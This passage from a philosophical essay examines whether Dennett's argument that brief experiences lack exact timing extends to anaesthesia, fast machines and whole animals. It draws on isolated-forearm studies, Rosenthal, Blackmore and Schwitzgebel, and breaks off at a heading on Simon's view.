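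Dennett imagined combining curare with a drug that does nothing for some hours and then wipes out all memory of them. The patient would feel the scalpel but be unable to move, and by the time she could speak she would have nothing to report. Dennett had no doubt that she would know during the operation that she was awake. He worried that real anaesthetics might be like this, since they often include a paralysing drug and some cause amnesia. One anaesthetist told him that when his team suspected a patient had been awake, they gave her scopolamine, which causes amnesia, "to get us off the hook".

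His answer drew on what anaesthetics do in the brain. They suppress the reticular formation, which normally arouses the cortex. Signals from the wound still reach the cortex but die out instead of spreading, so the brain can't complete the analysis that pain normally requires. He added in a footnote that one could test a paralysed patient directly by attaching electrodes to the nerves that control her muscles and letting her signal through them.

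*General Anesthesia* describes a simpler method, the isolated forearm technique. Before giving the paralysing drug, anaesthetists inflate a cuff around the patient's upper arm so that the drug doesn't reach her forearm. Then they ask her to squeeze a hand.

*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues, 2017) reports on 260 adults at six sites. The researchers spoke to each patient after intubation (the insertion of a breathing tube), which is a strong stimulus. Twelve patients (4.6%) responded with a squeeze, and five of these squeezed again to signal pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

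The rate was higher among younger people. Lennertz, Pryor and Raz (2022), in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, used the same technique with 338 patients aged 18 to 40. According to Medical Brief, 37 of them (11%) responded, and about half of those who responded indicated pain. Nobody remembered the commands, but Scimex's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* reports that one person clearly remembered the surgery.

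These patients may have obeyed the command unconsciously, but that is harder to believe of those who also signalled pain, since they had to understand a question about how they felt. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017), in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia*, found that a pattern of electrical brain activity typical of anaesthesia can occur in someone who responds deliberately, so such activity doesn't easily rule out experience.

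The studies tested people for only a short time after intubation, so they don't show that anyone was in pain for hours. They also don't show that the patients who failed to respond experienced nothing, since some may have been dreaming or unable to follow the instruction. But these are ordinary gaps in the evidence, and longer or more varied tests could fill some of them.

### Why hours are different

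When a patient hears a command, squeezes a hand, hears a second question and squeezes again, the exchange lasts well beyond the short period to which Dennett and Kinsbourne limit their argument. Each step depends on the one before. Every candidate for the onset of consciousness comes before the exchange ends, and the amnesia comes after it. If she felt pain and then forgot it, her case is like the party at which nobody wore a hat, and there is a fact about what she felt even if her doctors never find out.

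A long interval doesn't always help, however. Dennett also discusses Brazier's suggestion that anaesthetics might work by making people forget every moment as it passes, which is very different from forgetting an operation afterwards. If the brain can't hold on to a signal long enough to compare it with the next one, it can't recognise anything, and Dennett reports the conclusion that "a pain not recognized is no pain at all". Someone unconvinced might think that such a patient has a long series of tiny pains, but on the local claim about occurrence, there might be no fact about whether any of them occurred. An hour of this would help no more than a tenth of a second, for the same reason that a thousand 80-millisecond events helped no more than one.

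So it matters whether the events build on one another. If perceptions guide actions and memories of one minute shape the next for hours, some of these events last long enough to pass any reasonable threshold. Whether they were conscious is then a question for evidence and theory, and the argument about short intervals gives us no reason to think it has no answer.

Ordinary dreams are a less clear case than anaesthesia. The brain activity lasts long enough, and one scene affects the next, but much of the machinery for controlling behaviour may be switched off. Neuroscientists can find out how much, and they might discover that dreams share nearly everything that matters with waking experience, or almost nothing. If dreams share about half of it, there may be no fact about whether they are experiences. But that would be because the word "experience" is too vague to settle which half matters,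 however long the dream lasted. Dennett writes of having good reason for "drawing the lines around experience" in one place or another, which sounds more like deciding how to use a word than finding out something about sleep.

### Faster brains and faster machines

The disputed period lasts as long as it does in humans because our brains are slow. Dennett and Kinsbourne describe the observer's point of view as smeared across the brain, and say the smear would be negligible if brains computed at nearly the speed of light, as computers do.

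A rough calculation shows how great the difference is. A signal's travel time is the distance divided by its speed. The speeds here are round figures, and speeds in real nerve fibres vary a great deal.

| Path | Distance | Assumed speed | Delay (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across part of a brain | 10 cm | 10 metres per second | 10 milliseconds |
| Across a circuit board | 10 cm | half the speed of light | about 0.7 nanoseconds |
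| Between computers on two continents | 10,000 km | two thirds of the speed of light | 50 milliseconds |

The signal on the circuit board is about 15 million times faster than the one in the brain. If everything else in the brain sped up by the same factor, the 200 milliseconds between the two spots in colour phi would shrink to about 13 nanoseconds. There might still be no fact about exactly when the system became aware of red, but the indeterminacy would be too small to matter for almost any purpose.

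Real computers don't gain this much from fast wires alone. The length of the disputed period depends on how long the whole process of revision takes, and transmission is only part of that. A robot's program might spend half a second combining camera images and revising its estimate of where an object is. Within that half second, there would be no answer to exactly when the robot registered the object's position. A machine can also be slow because its parts are far apart, as in the last row of the table.

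Suppose, though, that an engineer builds a robot that finishes all its revisions within a microsecond. She can say almost exactly when it detected a disc, identified the shape and used the result to steer. There is practically no indeterminacy about the timing of anything it does. That doesn't help her decide whether it experiences the disc. The robot might be clearly unconscious, or its processes might have some of the effects that conscious events have in us but lack others, so that it is unclear whether any of them count as conscious. Making the robot ten times faster would not change which of these effects its processes have.

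If the threshold for consciousness were a fixed number of milliseconds, a fast machine that did everything a human brain does would, strangely, fail to be conscious only because none of its events lasted long enough. Someone who believes, like Dennett and Kinsbourne, that an event is conscious because of what it does should measure the threshold by the event's effects rather than its duration. How long a doubt about consciousness can last would then also depend on the system's speed. If a human brain and everything around it slowed down a million times, puzzles that now last 200 milliseconds would last more than two days.

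The same is true of the creature that lives for a tenth of a second. If it has a brain like ours, it dies before it finishes seeing the disc. If its brain worked 15 million times faster, it would do as much in its lifetime as a human brain does in about 17 days, and its short life would be no reason to doubt that it was conscious.

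## Did Dennett and his readers extend the argument to whole creatures?

The timing argument is about a person's brain over a fraction of a second, but Dennett also wrote for decades about which animals and machines are conscious. Sometimes he concluded that a creature is not conscious, sometimes that it is a borderline case or that the question is badly framed. Each conclusion needs a premise that colour phi and metacontrast don't provide.

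### What makes something an observer

The 1992 article contains one general statement about what a conscious subject is. People give different accounts of the same events depending on when someone questions them, and none of these accounts is the official one. Dennett and Kinsbourne write that when a part of the world comes in this way to "compose a skein of narratives", it is an observer, and that to be such an observer is to be something "it is like something to be".

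Whether an ant meets this condition depends on what counts as a narrative. If a narrative has to be something the creature could tell, the ant has none and is not an observer. But Dennett and Kinsbourne say that the brain's stream of contents is "only rather like a narrative". If a narrative only requires a series of contents that guide behaviour and revise one another, the ant might have a short, patchy one, and there may be no answer to whether it amounts to a skein. They don't choose between these readings or apply the condition to any animal or machine.

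The condition also doesn't follow from the timing argument. Someone could agree that the brain has no finish line and still think being an observer consists in something else, such as having a living body or what Block calls phenomenal consciousness.

In their reply to commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne touch on whether a whole subject is conscious when they answer Farah's complaint that they shed no light on the mechanisms of consciousness. They grant that a theorist could claim that a person who describes her experiences is really a zombie, a being that talks and acts like a conscious person but has no experiences. But they took it for granted that the people in the experiments were conscious, and hadn't thought it necessary to argue with people who still believe in zombies.

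### No experience without a belief in it

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett drew a stronger conclusion from the same puzzles and called it first-person operationalism. An operationalist defines a thing by the procedure that detects it, as someone might define intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. In *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*, a paper for a special issue of *Synthese*, Rosenthal quotes the central statement of the view, which is that it "brusquely denies the possibility in principle of consciousness of a stimulus" if the subject doesn't believe that she is conscious of it.

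As before, let $C(e)$ mean that event $e$ is conscious. Let $B(e)$ mean that the subject believes she is conscious of whatever $e$ represents. Then first-person operationalism implies

$$C(e)\rightarrow B(e)$$

If a creature can't have beliefs about its own experiences, then $B(e)$ is false for every event in its brain, so $C(e)$ is false for every event too. The claim that the creature is conscious is therefore false, not indeterminate. This is how someone can start from the claim that there is no fact about the disc and conclude that a dog is definitely not conscious.

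According to Rosenthal, Dennett concluded that non-human animals are probably never in conscious states. The main evidence that a content has become conscious is what people say about it, and animals can't talk. Researchers can train an animal to press a button when it sees something, but they do so with rewards, so the press may only be a conditioned response to a state that isn't conscious. Dennett also thought that contents which never become conscious are mere drafts and not, strictly speaking, mental states. On this view, a mouse that freezes at the sight of a cat isn't consciously seeing the cat, and the state that makes it freeze isn't a mental state.

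The worry about training gives us reason to doubt the evidence, but by itself it leaves open whether the mouse sees anything. To deny that it does, Dennett needs first-person operationalism, which rules out experiences that make no difference to what the subject does or believes. He also needs the premise that animals lack the relevant beliefs. Nothing about the timing of human perception shows that a chimpanzee can't believe that it sees a banana.

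There are two ways to get indeterminacy back. One is to say that "believes" is itself vague. A chimpanzee might have a state that keeps track of what it has seen and affects its choices, but is so crude that it is only a borderline case of a belief about its own seeing. If the chimpanzee has no clearer beliefs than this, so that $B(e)$ is never clearly true of it, then $C(e)$ is never clearly true either, and it could be indeterminate whether the chimpanzee is conscious. But this is because its beliefs are borderline cases, and they would still be borderline if its brain worked instantly.

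The other way starts from Dennett's claim that there are no fixed facts about a stream of consciousness apart from facts about probes, and concludes that there are no such facts about a creature nobody can question. But a probe can be a task as well as a question, and a mouse in a house with a cat faces many tasks. Dennett's claim is also about what is in a stream of consciousness, not about which creatures have one.

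### A problem with the disc

First-person operationalism is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no fact about whether the viewer in the metacontrast experiment was conscious of the disc. She sincerely denies seeing it. If she never believed that she was conscious of it, then first-person operationalism implies that she was not, and the Stalinesque account is true.

Dennett could answer that she may have believed for a moment that she experienced the disc, before the ring displaced the belief. There would then be no fact about whether she experienced the disc only if there were no fact about whether she briefly had that belief. That may be so, because it is hard to say how long a brain state must last, or how much it must affect, before it counts as a belief. But then Dennett can't use the principle to explain why there is no fact about the disc, because the same question arises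 about the belief.

### Rosenthal's objections

Rosenthal agrees with Dennett's advice to develop a theory of human consciousness first and then "look and see which features of that account apply to which animals". Many researchers instead look for behaviour that seems to indicate consciousness. Rosenthal thinks such behaviour shows only that an animal has mental states, which may all be unconscious.

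His best example is Helen, a rhesus monkey whose primary visual cortex surgeons removed in the 1960s. People with damage there report seeing nothing in the affected part of their visual field, yet they often guess correctly what is in it, which is called blindsight. After adjusting, Helen could walk around obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in mid-air. If her vision was unconscious, as Rosenthal infers from the human cases, then fluent and flexible behaviour can't establish that an animal sees consciously. The inference isn't certain, since the one person known to have lost all conscious vision in this way, a patient called TN, avoids obstacles much less comfortably than Helen did.

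Rosenthal, however, rejects Dennett's theory. He thinks Dennett mistakes the signs of a conscious state for what makes it conscious. Most of our conscious states don't affect what we do, and many are too brief even to leave a memory. A report is good evidence of an experience because it expresses the person's awareness of being in that state, but she can have that awareness without saying anything. Rosenthal therefore prefers his own higher-order theory, which identifies this awareness with a thought, and he now also uses it to resolve Dennett's puzzles about timing.

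Another objection draws on Dennett's earlier work on the intentional stance, which holds that we can attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour they help to explain as rational. On this view, we can explain a man's behaviour by a desire that he sincerely denies having. This makes it hard to maintain that unconscious states are only drafts of mental states. Rosenthal reports that Dennett acknowledged the problem in 2018.

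Rosenthal also argues that many animals have the thoughts his theory requires. An infant has to learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice, and animals have to learn similar connections. He says no single sense can represent such a connection, so the infant or animal must have a simple thought that one kind of sensation goes with another. One might object that the thought is only about the face and the voice. Rosenthal replies that the infant has access to them only through its sensations, but this isn't convincing, because someone who can see a house only through a window need not be thinking about the window.

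Rosenthal has more direct evidence from Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig, who in 1995 tested three macaques with blindsight in the right half of their visual field. The monkeys had to touch the place on a screen where a stimulus had appeared. On some trials they could instead touch a different place to indicate that there had been no stimulus. When the stimulus fell in the affected half, they chose "no stimulus" whenever they could, but when they had to pick a location they were often right. They never chose "no stimulus" for stimuli in the intact half, and Rosenthal concludes that they saw those stimuli consciously.

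He thinks this avoids Dennett's worry about training, because the "no stimulus" response tests for *unconscious* seeing, and the monkeys fail that test with their good side. But a defender of Dennett could say that the damaged side produces weak signals and the good side strong ones, and that the monkeys had learned to treat weak signals like a blank screen. Both responses might then be conditioned, and neither would reveal an experience. The experiment shows that the monkeys' vision differs between the two sides much as it does in human patients, which is some reason to think that vision on the good side is conscious in both.

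Rosenthal and Dennett disagree about which conscious states animals have, but both treat the question as having a determinate answer. Rosenthal thinks many animals probably have conscious sensations but not conscious thoughts, because he thinks creatures become aware of their thoughts by learning a language. On Dennett's theory, as Rosenthal explains it, these animals have neither.

### Wise birds and reptiles with gumption

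In "Animal Consciousness: What Matters and Why" (1995), Dennett came much closer to the global claim, building explicitly on his earlier argument about humans. He said he had given reasons in *Consciousness Explained* to think that, in adult humans, there is no principled way to tell when, or whether, a particular item becomes conscious. He concluded that consciousness isn't all or nothing even in the case we understand best. If this is right, he argued, the idea of a line between creatures it is like something to be and mere automata begins to look like a product of our traditional assumptions. Asking whether all mammals are conscious becomes rather like asking whether any birds are wise or any reptiles have gumption.

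This move from single contents in a human brain to whole creatures supports less than it may seem to. Many people deny that a creature could be a borderline case of consciousness because they assume that consciousness must be either present or absent. The argument about the disc, if it works, shows that they shouldn't assume this. But there could still be a sharp line between conscious creatures and the rest, even if this is a bad reason to believe in one. Similarly, a company may have no exact rule about which of its letters count as official, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about which companies exist.

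Dennett's conclusion needs a further premise, that only the traditional picture gave the question about animals a clear meaning. Someone could drop that picture and still ask whether a lizard ever has events like a person's long, vivid pain, which affects the person's memory, mood, plans and speech. The answer might be a clear "no" if all the lizard's events fall far short of this, or a clear "yes" if some come close.

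In the same article, Dennett says that to be conscious, a creature must have a certain organisation of information that gives it powers such as reflecting on its own states. He thinks that humans quickly achieve this organisation and that no other species does, although some may have something similar. He therefore seems to deny that other animals are conscious, but leaves some doubt about how similar their organisation would have to be to count. Given this doubt, readers understandably disagree about the article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it for the view that only humans are conscious, while other readers have taken it to imply that there is no fact of the matter about whether some animals are conscious. Dennett reprinted it in his 1998 collection *Brainchildren*, which is probably the work that Schwitzgebel cites as a defence of a grey zone.

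The claim about human organisation also depends on Dennett's premise, unrelated to timing, that human consciousness is largely a product of culture. He thought children acquire it by learning a language and picking up habits of talking to themselves. Block disputes this in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, arguing that "consciousness" covers several different things and that Dennett's claims about them are either untrue or not new. Culture may well give a child the concept of consciousness and the habit of reflecting on her own mind, but it is much less plausible that she needs culture to feel pain when she is burned.

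### Grades of sentience

Dennett makes a simpler argument for borderline creatures in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He asks what sentience (the capacity to feel) adds to mere sensitivity, which even a thermostat or a light meter has. He cautiously suggests that there may be no extra ingredient, and that sentience comes in every grade, from very simple, robot-like forms to the human one. We have to draw lines for moral purposes, but he thinks it very unlikely that we will discover a natural threshold.

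This argument needs the premises that species differ only in how much of certain abilities they have, and that only those abilities matter to whether a creature feels anything. It doesn't involve the order of events in the brain, so someone who accepted both premises would have a reason to expect borderline creatures even if every human experience began at an exact instant. Someone who thinks that sentience requires some special ingredient could accept everything Dennett says about colour phi and still reject the argument.

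### Fame in the brain

Dennett also compared being conscious to being famous. Dennett (2001), in *Are We Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, endorses a version of global workspace theory and uses the comparison to correct a mistake he thinks it invites, which is to treat consciousness as a further effect of a content's influence throughout the brain. He thinks being conscious is having that influence, just as being famous is being widely known and talked about. In his example, a writer called Jim has just finished a brilliant first novel. *Time* is about to put him on its cover, and a television appearance and a book tour are arranged. Then an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and nobody pays attention to anything else for a month. Jim would have become famous without the earthquake, but he doesn't, because people never come to know and talk about him.

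Andy Warhol said that in the future everyone would be famous for fifteen minutes. Dennett treats this as a joke that stretches the word "famous" too far. If hundreds of millions of people watched someone for fifteen minutes and then forgot him, he was never famous. This suggests that a content that dominates the brain very briefly and has no further effects isn't conscious. For contents that last somewhat longer, the comparison with fame supports indeterminacy, since nobody thinks an exact number of admirers or days makes a person famous.

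In Dennett's comparison of consciousness to fame, the famous thing is a content and the society is a brain. The comparison leaves open how large or complicated the society must be. A baker whom all fifty people in a village know and talk about is famous there and unknown everywhere else. If fame within the village is enough, a content that spreads through a bee's small brain may be as conscious as one that spreads through ours; if it isn't, the bee may have no conscious contents. Dennett says that theorists who explain what happens after a content spreads may seem to leave out the subject, when in fact they are analysing it. On this view, there is no extra person for whom the contents are famous, but that doesn't settle which collections of processes make up a subject.

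### Dennett's later remarks on animals and machines

Dennett's later statements vary in how definitely they attribute consciousness to animals. In Joshua Rothman's 2017 *New Yorker* profile, *Daniel Dennett's Science of the Soul*, Dennett is fond of the phrase "sort of". He holds that parts of the brain sort of know and sort of decide, and that animals sort of have consciousness by human standards. In a panel discussion, he said without reservation that chickens and octopuses are conscious. He hesitated over bees before saying yes, and then wondered whether what they do should be called consciousness.

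In his 2018 reply to Rosenthal, Dennett wrote that he had sometimes played down the difference between humans and other animals to avoid provoking his colleagues, and that he now wanted to stress it again. He doubted that dogs have thoughts about their own mental states, but he called human consciousness far *richer* than animal consciousness, which suggests that animals have some. In a 2019 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he said that dogs presumably don't think there is anything it is like to be them, "even if there is". That remark is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of first-person operationalism, which rules out there being anything it is like to be a creature that has no beliefs about the matter.

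These statements don't form a single theory. Dennett could consistently say that animals lack reflective consciousness but have simpler capacities to various degrees, so whether to call them conscious is partly a choice of words. Perhaps that was his settled view, but he didn't always distinguish the different uses of "conscious".

Dennett was more consistent about machines. In *Consciousness Explained*, he compared human consciousness to a program running on the brain's parallel hardware and saw no reason in principle why a machine with the right organisation couldn't be conscious. In *What Can We Do?*, a 2019 essay on artificial intelligence, he still thought conscious machines were possible but argued that we should build intelligent tools instead. In "The Problem with Counterfeit People" (2023), he called for laws against passing off artificial systems as human, which would make sense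 whether or not the systems are conscious. None of these arguments depends on the disputed fraction of a second.

The table sorts his main conclusions by what they would mean for a creature or machine.

| Conclusion | Where Dennett supports it | Premise that the timing argument doesn't supply |
|---|---|---|
| It is not conscious | First-person operationalism (1991); the need for a human-like organisation of information (1995) | It lacks beliefs about its own experiences, or the organisation that makes such beliefs possible |
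| It is a borderline case | *Kinds of Minds* (1996); "sort of" conscious (2017) | The abilities that matter come in small grades, and nothing else matters |
| The question is badly framed | The comparison with wise birds (1995) | "Conscious" has no clear use for whole creatures once we give up the picture of a light that is on or off |

### From blurred edges to nothing at all

Some of the 1992 commentators also drew conclusions beyond timing. In their reply, Dennett and Kinsbourne say that Antony, Glymour and colleagues, and Aronson and colleagues accused them of eliminativism, the view that consciousness doesn't exist. Lloyd and Van Gulick accused them of anti-realism about it.

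Antony inferred that if experiences have no exact boundaries in time, they can have no role in how the brain works. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that this doesn't follow, because the events have their effects whether or not they qualify as conscious. Lloyd thought that their theory wasn't about consciousness, and that their arguments fail because the reality of experience is undeniable. They reply by distinguishing how consciousness seems from how it is. They trace such objections to the assumption that "every real thing must be in its own box". On that assumption, if no system in the brain contains all the conscious events and nothing else, there are no conscious events.

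The reply works against anyone who argues that consciousness is unreal because it has no exact boundaries. It works less well against a commentator who, like Block, thinks Dennett and Kinsbourne have changed the subject and are describing only what conscious states do.

This mistake differs from confusing the local claim with the global one, because an eliminativist, like a strong illusionist, gives a definite "no" for everyone, including the people in the experiments. But both mistakes draw a conclusion about the whole creature from a doubt about the edges of one experience.

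The reply discusses 28 commentaries, not counting the editor's, and attributes eliminativism or anti-realism to five of them. It doesn't report anyone inferring that there is no fact about whether some animal or machine is conscious. This is weak evidence about how people reason in general, because the commentaries were about timing and the people being criticized wrote the summaries.

### Blackmore's clock

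The psychologist Susan Blackmore reached wider conclusions by trying to observe her own experience as it happened. In *There Is No Stream of Consciousness* (2002), she considers what happens when you are busy and suddenly notice that a clock is striking. You can often count back and realise that it has already struck three times. You seem to remember those strokes, but a moment earlier you would have said that you weren't aware of any clock. Blackmore thinks there is no answer to whether you were conscious of the strokes as they happened. She thinks the brain contains many such threads at any time, any of which you could trace back, and concludes that there is no single stream of experiences.

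So far this is the local claim extended from a fraction of a second to several seconds. It doesn't cast doubt on whether *you* are conscious, since you were busy with something else and you notice the fourth stroke. Blackmore says that whenever she asks "Am I conscious now?" the answer is yes. But she suspects that asking the question brings about the sense of being a self with experiences, and that things may be very different when nobody asks.

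That suspicion is an extra premise, and she adds another when she turns to machines. In *Consciousness in Meme Machines* (2003), she argues that human-like consciousness is an illusion, meaning that it exists but isn't what it seems. In her view, memes (ideas, habits and skills that people copy from one another) build the illusion of a self who has a stream of experiences, and a machine that could imitate people would acquire the same illusion and think it was conscious. She leaves open what remains of consciousness in a creature without memes.

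Her conclusion about machines therefore depends on what imitation does, and she could have reached it without the clock. She thinks we don't know about creatures without memes, which isn't the global claim either. If her suspicion about asking is right and most animals can't ask, the natural conclusion is that those animals never have this sort of consciousness, which is a definite "no" for much the same reason as under first-person operationalism.

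### How common is the confusion?

Others have discussed which animals are conscious without extending the argument from moments of experience to whole creatures. Elton (1993), in *Human and Animal Consciousness*, looks for conditions that a creature must meet to have conscious experience. He argues that having a body and brain like ours isn't enough for an animal to have sensations like ours. He also separates short-term phenomenal consciousness from a longer-term, personal kind, and thinks the second matters for the pleasures and pains we ought to care about. A creature might clearly meet or clearly fail his conditions, so they don't imply that it can be indeterminate whether a creature is conscious. His distinction between the two kinds of consciousness is about what matters morally.

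*Consciousness must be adaptive* (2024), a blog post, quotes the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which cites strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds and a "realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. The declaration also states that much is still uncertain. This language describes what we don't yet know and doesn't imply that the question of which animals are conscious has no answer.

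Dennett's own 1995 article is therefore the clearest example of moving from the lack of a fact about single contents to doubts about whole creatures. Even there, calling the move a confusion may be unfair. Dennett says only that the line between creatures *begins to look like* a product of tradition, and he had other reasons for doubting that there is one. But a reader who takes the passage as a complete argument will make the mistake, because it includes no premise about what animals can do.

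The evidence therefore shows that people sometimes conflate the two claims, or come close to it, but not that they do so often. Nobody appears to have surveyed philosophers or neuroscientists about this, and a few well-known texts are not a representative sample. In these texts, it is at least as common for people to mistakenly infer "there is no such thing as experience" from "this experience has no exact boundary".

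## Can it be a borderline matter whether a creature or machine is conscious?

Dennett's comparison of conscious animals with wise birds lacked a premise about what animals can do, which Schwitzgebel supplies in his defence of borderline consciousness. He argues that whatever consciousness depends on varies almost continuously from one species to the next, so it would be surprising if there were an exact line between conscious and unconscious creatures. His opponents reply that a borderline case of consciousness makes no sense, even if the underlying biology varies gradually.

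### Four possible answers

Which systems are conscious, if we consider everything from electrons and sponges to lizards, people and computers? According to Schwitzgebel, the complete answer must take one of four forms:

1. Nothing is conscious.
2. Everything is conscious.
3. Some systems are conscious and the rest are not, with a sharp line between them.
4. Some systems are conscious, some are not, and some are borderline cases.

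He addresses the argument to people who think consciousness arises from ordinary biological or functional processes, and says they should reject the first three answers.

Most people find it unbelievable that nothing is conscious, or that everything is. Schwitzgebel adds that neither answer really avoids the choice between a sharp line and borderline cases. If every electron is conscious, is every pair of electrons also a conscious system, even if one is in your thumb and the other is in a distant star? If every combination counts, each particle in your body belongs to something like $10^{10^{79}}$ conscious systems. A panpsychist (someone who thinks that everything is conscious) will probably want to exclude most of these combinations, and must then say whether the line between the conscious combinations and the others is sharp.

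Eliminativists deny that anything is conscious, often because they think the concept includes false assumptions, such as that consciousness is immaterial. But they can still accept that some ordinary psychological property is present when you feel a pinch and absent from the processes that keep you balanced. Schwitzgebel calls this property quasi-consciousness and asks whether quasi-consciousness has a sharp boundary. An eliminativist could fairly answer that this changes the subject. On her view, a snail definitely lacks phenomenal consciousness, even if it is a borderline case of quasi-consciousness.

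Schwitzgebel's earlier version of the argument about animals, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), listed human exceptionalism instead of eliminativism. Limiting consciousness to humans doesn't avoid the problem either, because our ancestors changed gradually. A sharp line would still have to fall somewhere in their history, perhaps between *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*.

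### Against a sharp line

Most scientific theories imply that a creature is conscious if it has *enough* of something. Some researchers look for trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect two events separated by a gap in time. This leaves open how long the gap must be and which senses the animal must be able to use. Workspace theorists look at how widely a creature's nervous system shares information, and even a jellyfish's does this to some degree, using nerve signals to coordinate movements of the whole body. None of these theories gives a reason to put the cut-off at one exact point.

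Continuous variation doesn't quite establish that the boundary is blurred. The amount of water in a tank varies continuously, but the tank either contains more than ten litres or it doesn't. Schwitzgebel considers a series of properties with sharp boundaries like this, each requiring a slightly larger workspace than the last, and supposes that exactly one of them is consciousness. He asks whether anything important changes at the workspace size consciousness requires. If it does, we should be able to find the change. If it doesn't, we have no reason to care about consciousness more than the neighbouring properties.

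A defender of the sharp line might compare the start of consciousness to water freezing. Water cools gradually, but several of its properties change at once when it turns into ice. If consciousness began in a similar way, we would expect memory, attention and planning to change together. Schwitzgebel finds no evidence that this always happens as people fall asleep or come round from an anaesthetic, as a foetus develops, or as we move from simpler to more complex species.

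The defender could instead say that consciousness switches on abruptly while everything else changes gradually. But then consciousness would make almost no difference to what a creature does, and we could learn little from its behaviour or brain activity about whether it was conscious.

Experiments on ignition suggest that the change can be abrupt when people are shown something near the limit of what they can perceive. Schwitzgebel accepts that abrupt transitions may be typical, but his opponents need every transition in every species to be abrupt. He points out that even water passes through intermediate states as it freezes. Anyone who says that borderline consciousness is impossible must therefore rule it out even for a millisecond. A more modest opponent could allow such moments and claim only that every actual species is either clearly conscious or clearly not. Schwitzgebel's point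 about freezing doesn't refute that claim, which depends on the evidence about animals.

Another way to defend a sharp line is what Schwitzgebel calls the Luminous Penny View. Having one penny is definitely different from having no money, although it makes almost no difference to what you can buy. Similarly, the simplest conscious creature might have only a tiny amount of experience. If your visual field shrank to a single grey dot, which then disappeared, you would definitely see something until the dot was gone.

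Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to find a creature with only a tiny amount of consciousness. A lizard can see a great deal, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees much more than a grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. To find such minimal consciousness, we would have to consider something as simple as a thermostat, as Chalmers did, or believe that some animal with complex senses experiences only a dot.

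This is one of the weaker steps in the argument because it assumes that what a creature consciously sees roughly matches what its senses can detect. Blindsight suggests that a creature can detect things it doesn't consciously see, so it might have good eyesight and hardly any visual experience. It would still be odd for a lizard to consciously see only a single dot, but not clearly odder than the other options.

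### The argument doesn't depend on timing

No step in the argument about lizards and snails depends on experiences lacking exact starting times or on the brain revising what people perceive. The argument would be just as strong if neuroscientists could date the start of every human experience to the microsecond.

Some of Schwitzgebel's examples of possible borderline cases involve time. If researchers show people an image for 200 milliseconds and then mask it, most people consciously see it. At 30 milliseconds, most people don't, on the standard view. In between, people are often unsure. Schwitzgebel suggests that on a theory that ties consciousness to what people can report, an image might be borderline conscious if people could report it in response to some prompts but not others. The steady hum of a refrigerator might also be a borderline case when you aren't attending to it.

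He therefore reaches a version of the local claim about occurrence without relying on the puzzle about Orwellian and Stalinesque revision. He reasons that if consciousness requires enough of some process, a stimulus may set off only part of that process.

Whole organisms might also be borderline conscious, such as some animals of intermediate complexity, a foetus at some stage of development, or an adult between dreamless sleep and waking. The adult isn't a borderline conscious *creature*, though, because she is clearly conscious once she wakes up. Schwitzgebel thinks we should expect borderline cases wherever we can arrange a series of tiny steps from a clearly unconscious system to a clearly conscious one, but he doesn't claim that any particular species is borderline conscious.

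### A dim light is still on

It seems impossible to imagine what it is like to be a borderline conscious snail. A snail with even a vague feeling of dampness or a faint urge to move is conscious, because a faint feeling is still a feeling, and a snail that feels nothing isn't conscious.

Drowsiness doesn't help show that consciousness can be borderline either. In the blog post *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers grants that a person can be only partly awake, but insists that it is "definitely, determinately, like something" to be in that state. Goff found the objection to borderline cases so convincing that he accepted panpsychism to avoid them.

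A related objection is that we can't settle whether a creature is conscious by choosing a definition. We can make "bald" more precise however we like without changing the man. But if a mouse is in pain, its pain doesn't seem to depend on how anyone uses a word. Chin quotes Chalmers's remark that we can't "define the mouse's experience into or out of existence".

These intuitions are powerful, but they aren't yet an argument that borderline cases don't exist. Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have tried to provide one.

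### Antony: nothing to vary

Antony, who had commented on the 1992 article, later argued in *Are Our Concepts Conscious State and Conscious Creature Vague* that our concepts of a conscious state and a conscious creature are sharp. He thinks that to understand a vague concept such as *bald*, we must be able to imagine a series of cases in which some feature gradually changes. We can picture a row of men, each with slightly less hair than the one before, with borderline cases somewhere in the middle. But he argues that we can't imagine such a series for conscious states.

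Baldness has borderline cases because hair can be lost gradually, so borderline consciousness would need something that can be lost in the same way. We can't gradually remove a state's felt quality or point of view, since a state that has any of either is already conscious. We could gradually simplify its physical or functional structure, but Antony says our concept of consciousness doesn't include any such structure, because materialists, dualists and idealists share the concept while disagreeing about what consciousness depends on.

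If he is right, many theories of consciousness face a problem. Suppose being conscious is the same as having a brain process $F$, which is complicated and can be partly present. Then a borderline case of $F$ is also a borderline case of consciousness. So if consciousness has no borderline cases, it can't be $F$. *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) applies this reasoning to identity theory, which says that conscious states are brain states, and to functionalism, which says that a state is conscious because of its role in the whole system. Dualism also faces a problem if it relies on laws that link conscious states to complex physical or functional states, since those laws would have to match something with a sharp boundary to something without one.

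Antony and Schwitzgebel therefore largely agree that a theory of this kind requires borderline cases. Schwitzgebel accepts such theories and concludes that borderline cases exist. Someone who is more certain that borderline cases are impossible than that such theories are true can reject the theories instead.

But Antony's conclusion about theories of consciousness requires our concept of consciousness to be correct as well as sharp, and a sharp concept can be wrong. Schwitzgebel points out that people in 1500 had the concepts of gold and of living things without knowing much about either. They might have thought that lead shaded gradually into gold, and that everything was either alive or not. The truth was closer to the reverse, yet their words still referred to real things. Antony himself compares consciousness with life and allows that our concept might change as we learn more. So his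 argument is better evidence about how we now think of consciousness than about what consciousness is.

### Simon: zombies and borderline cases

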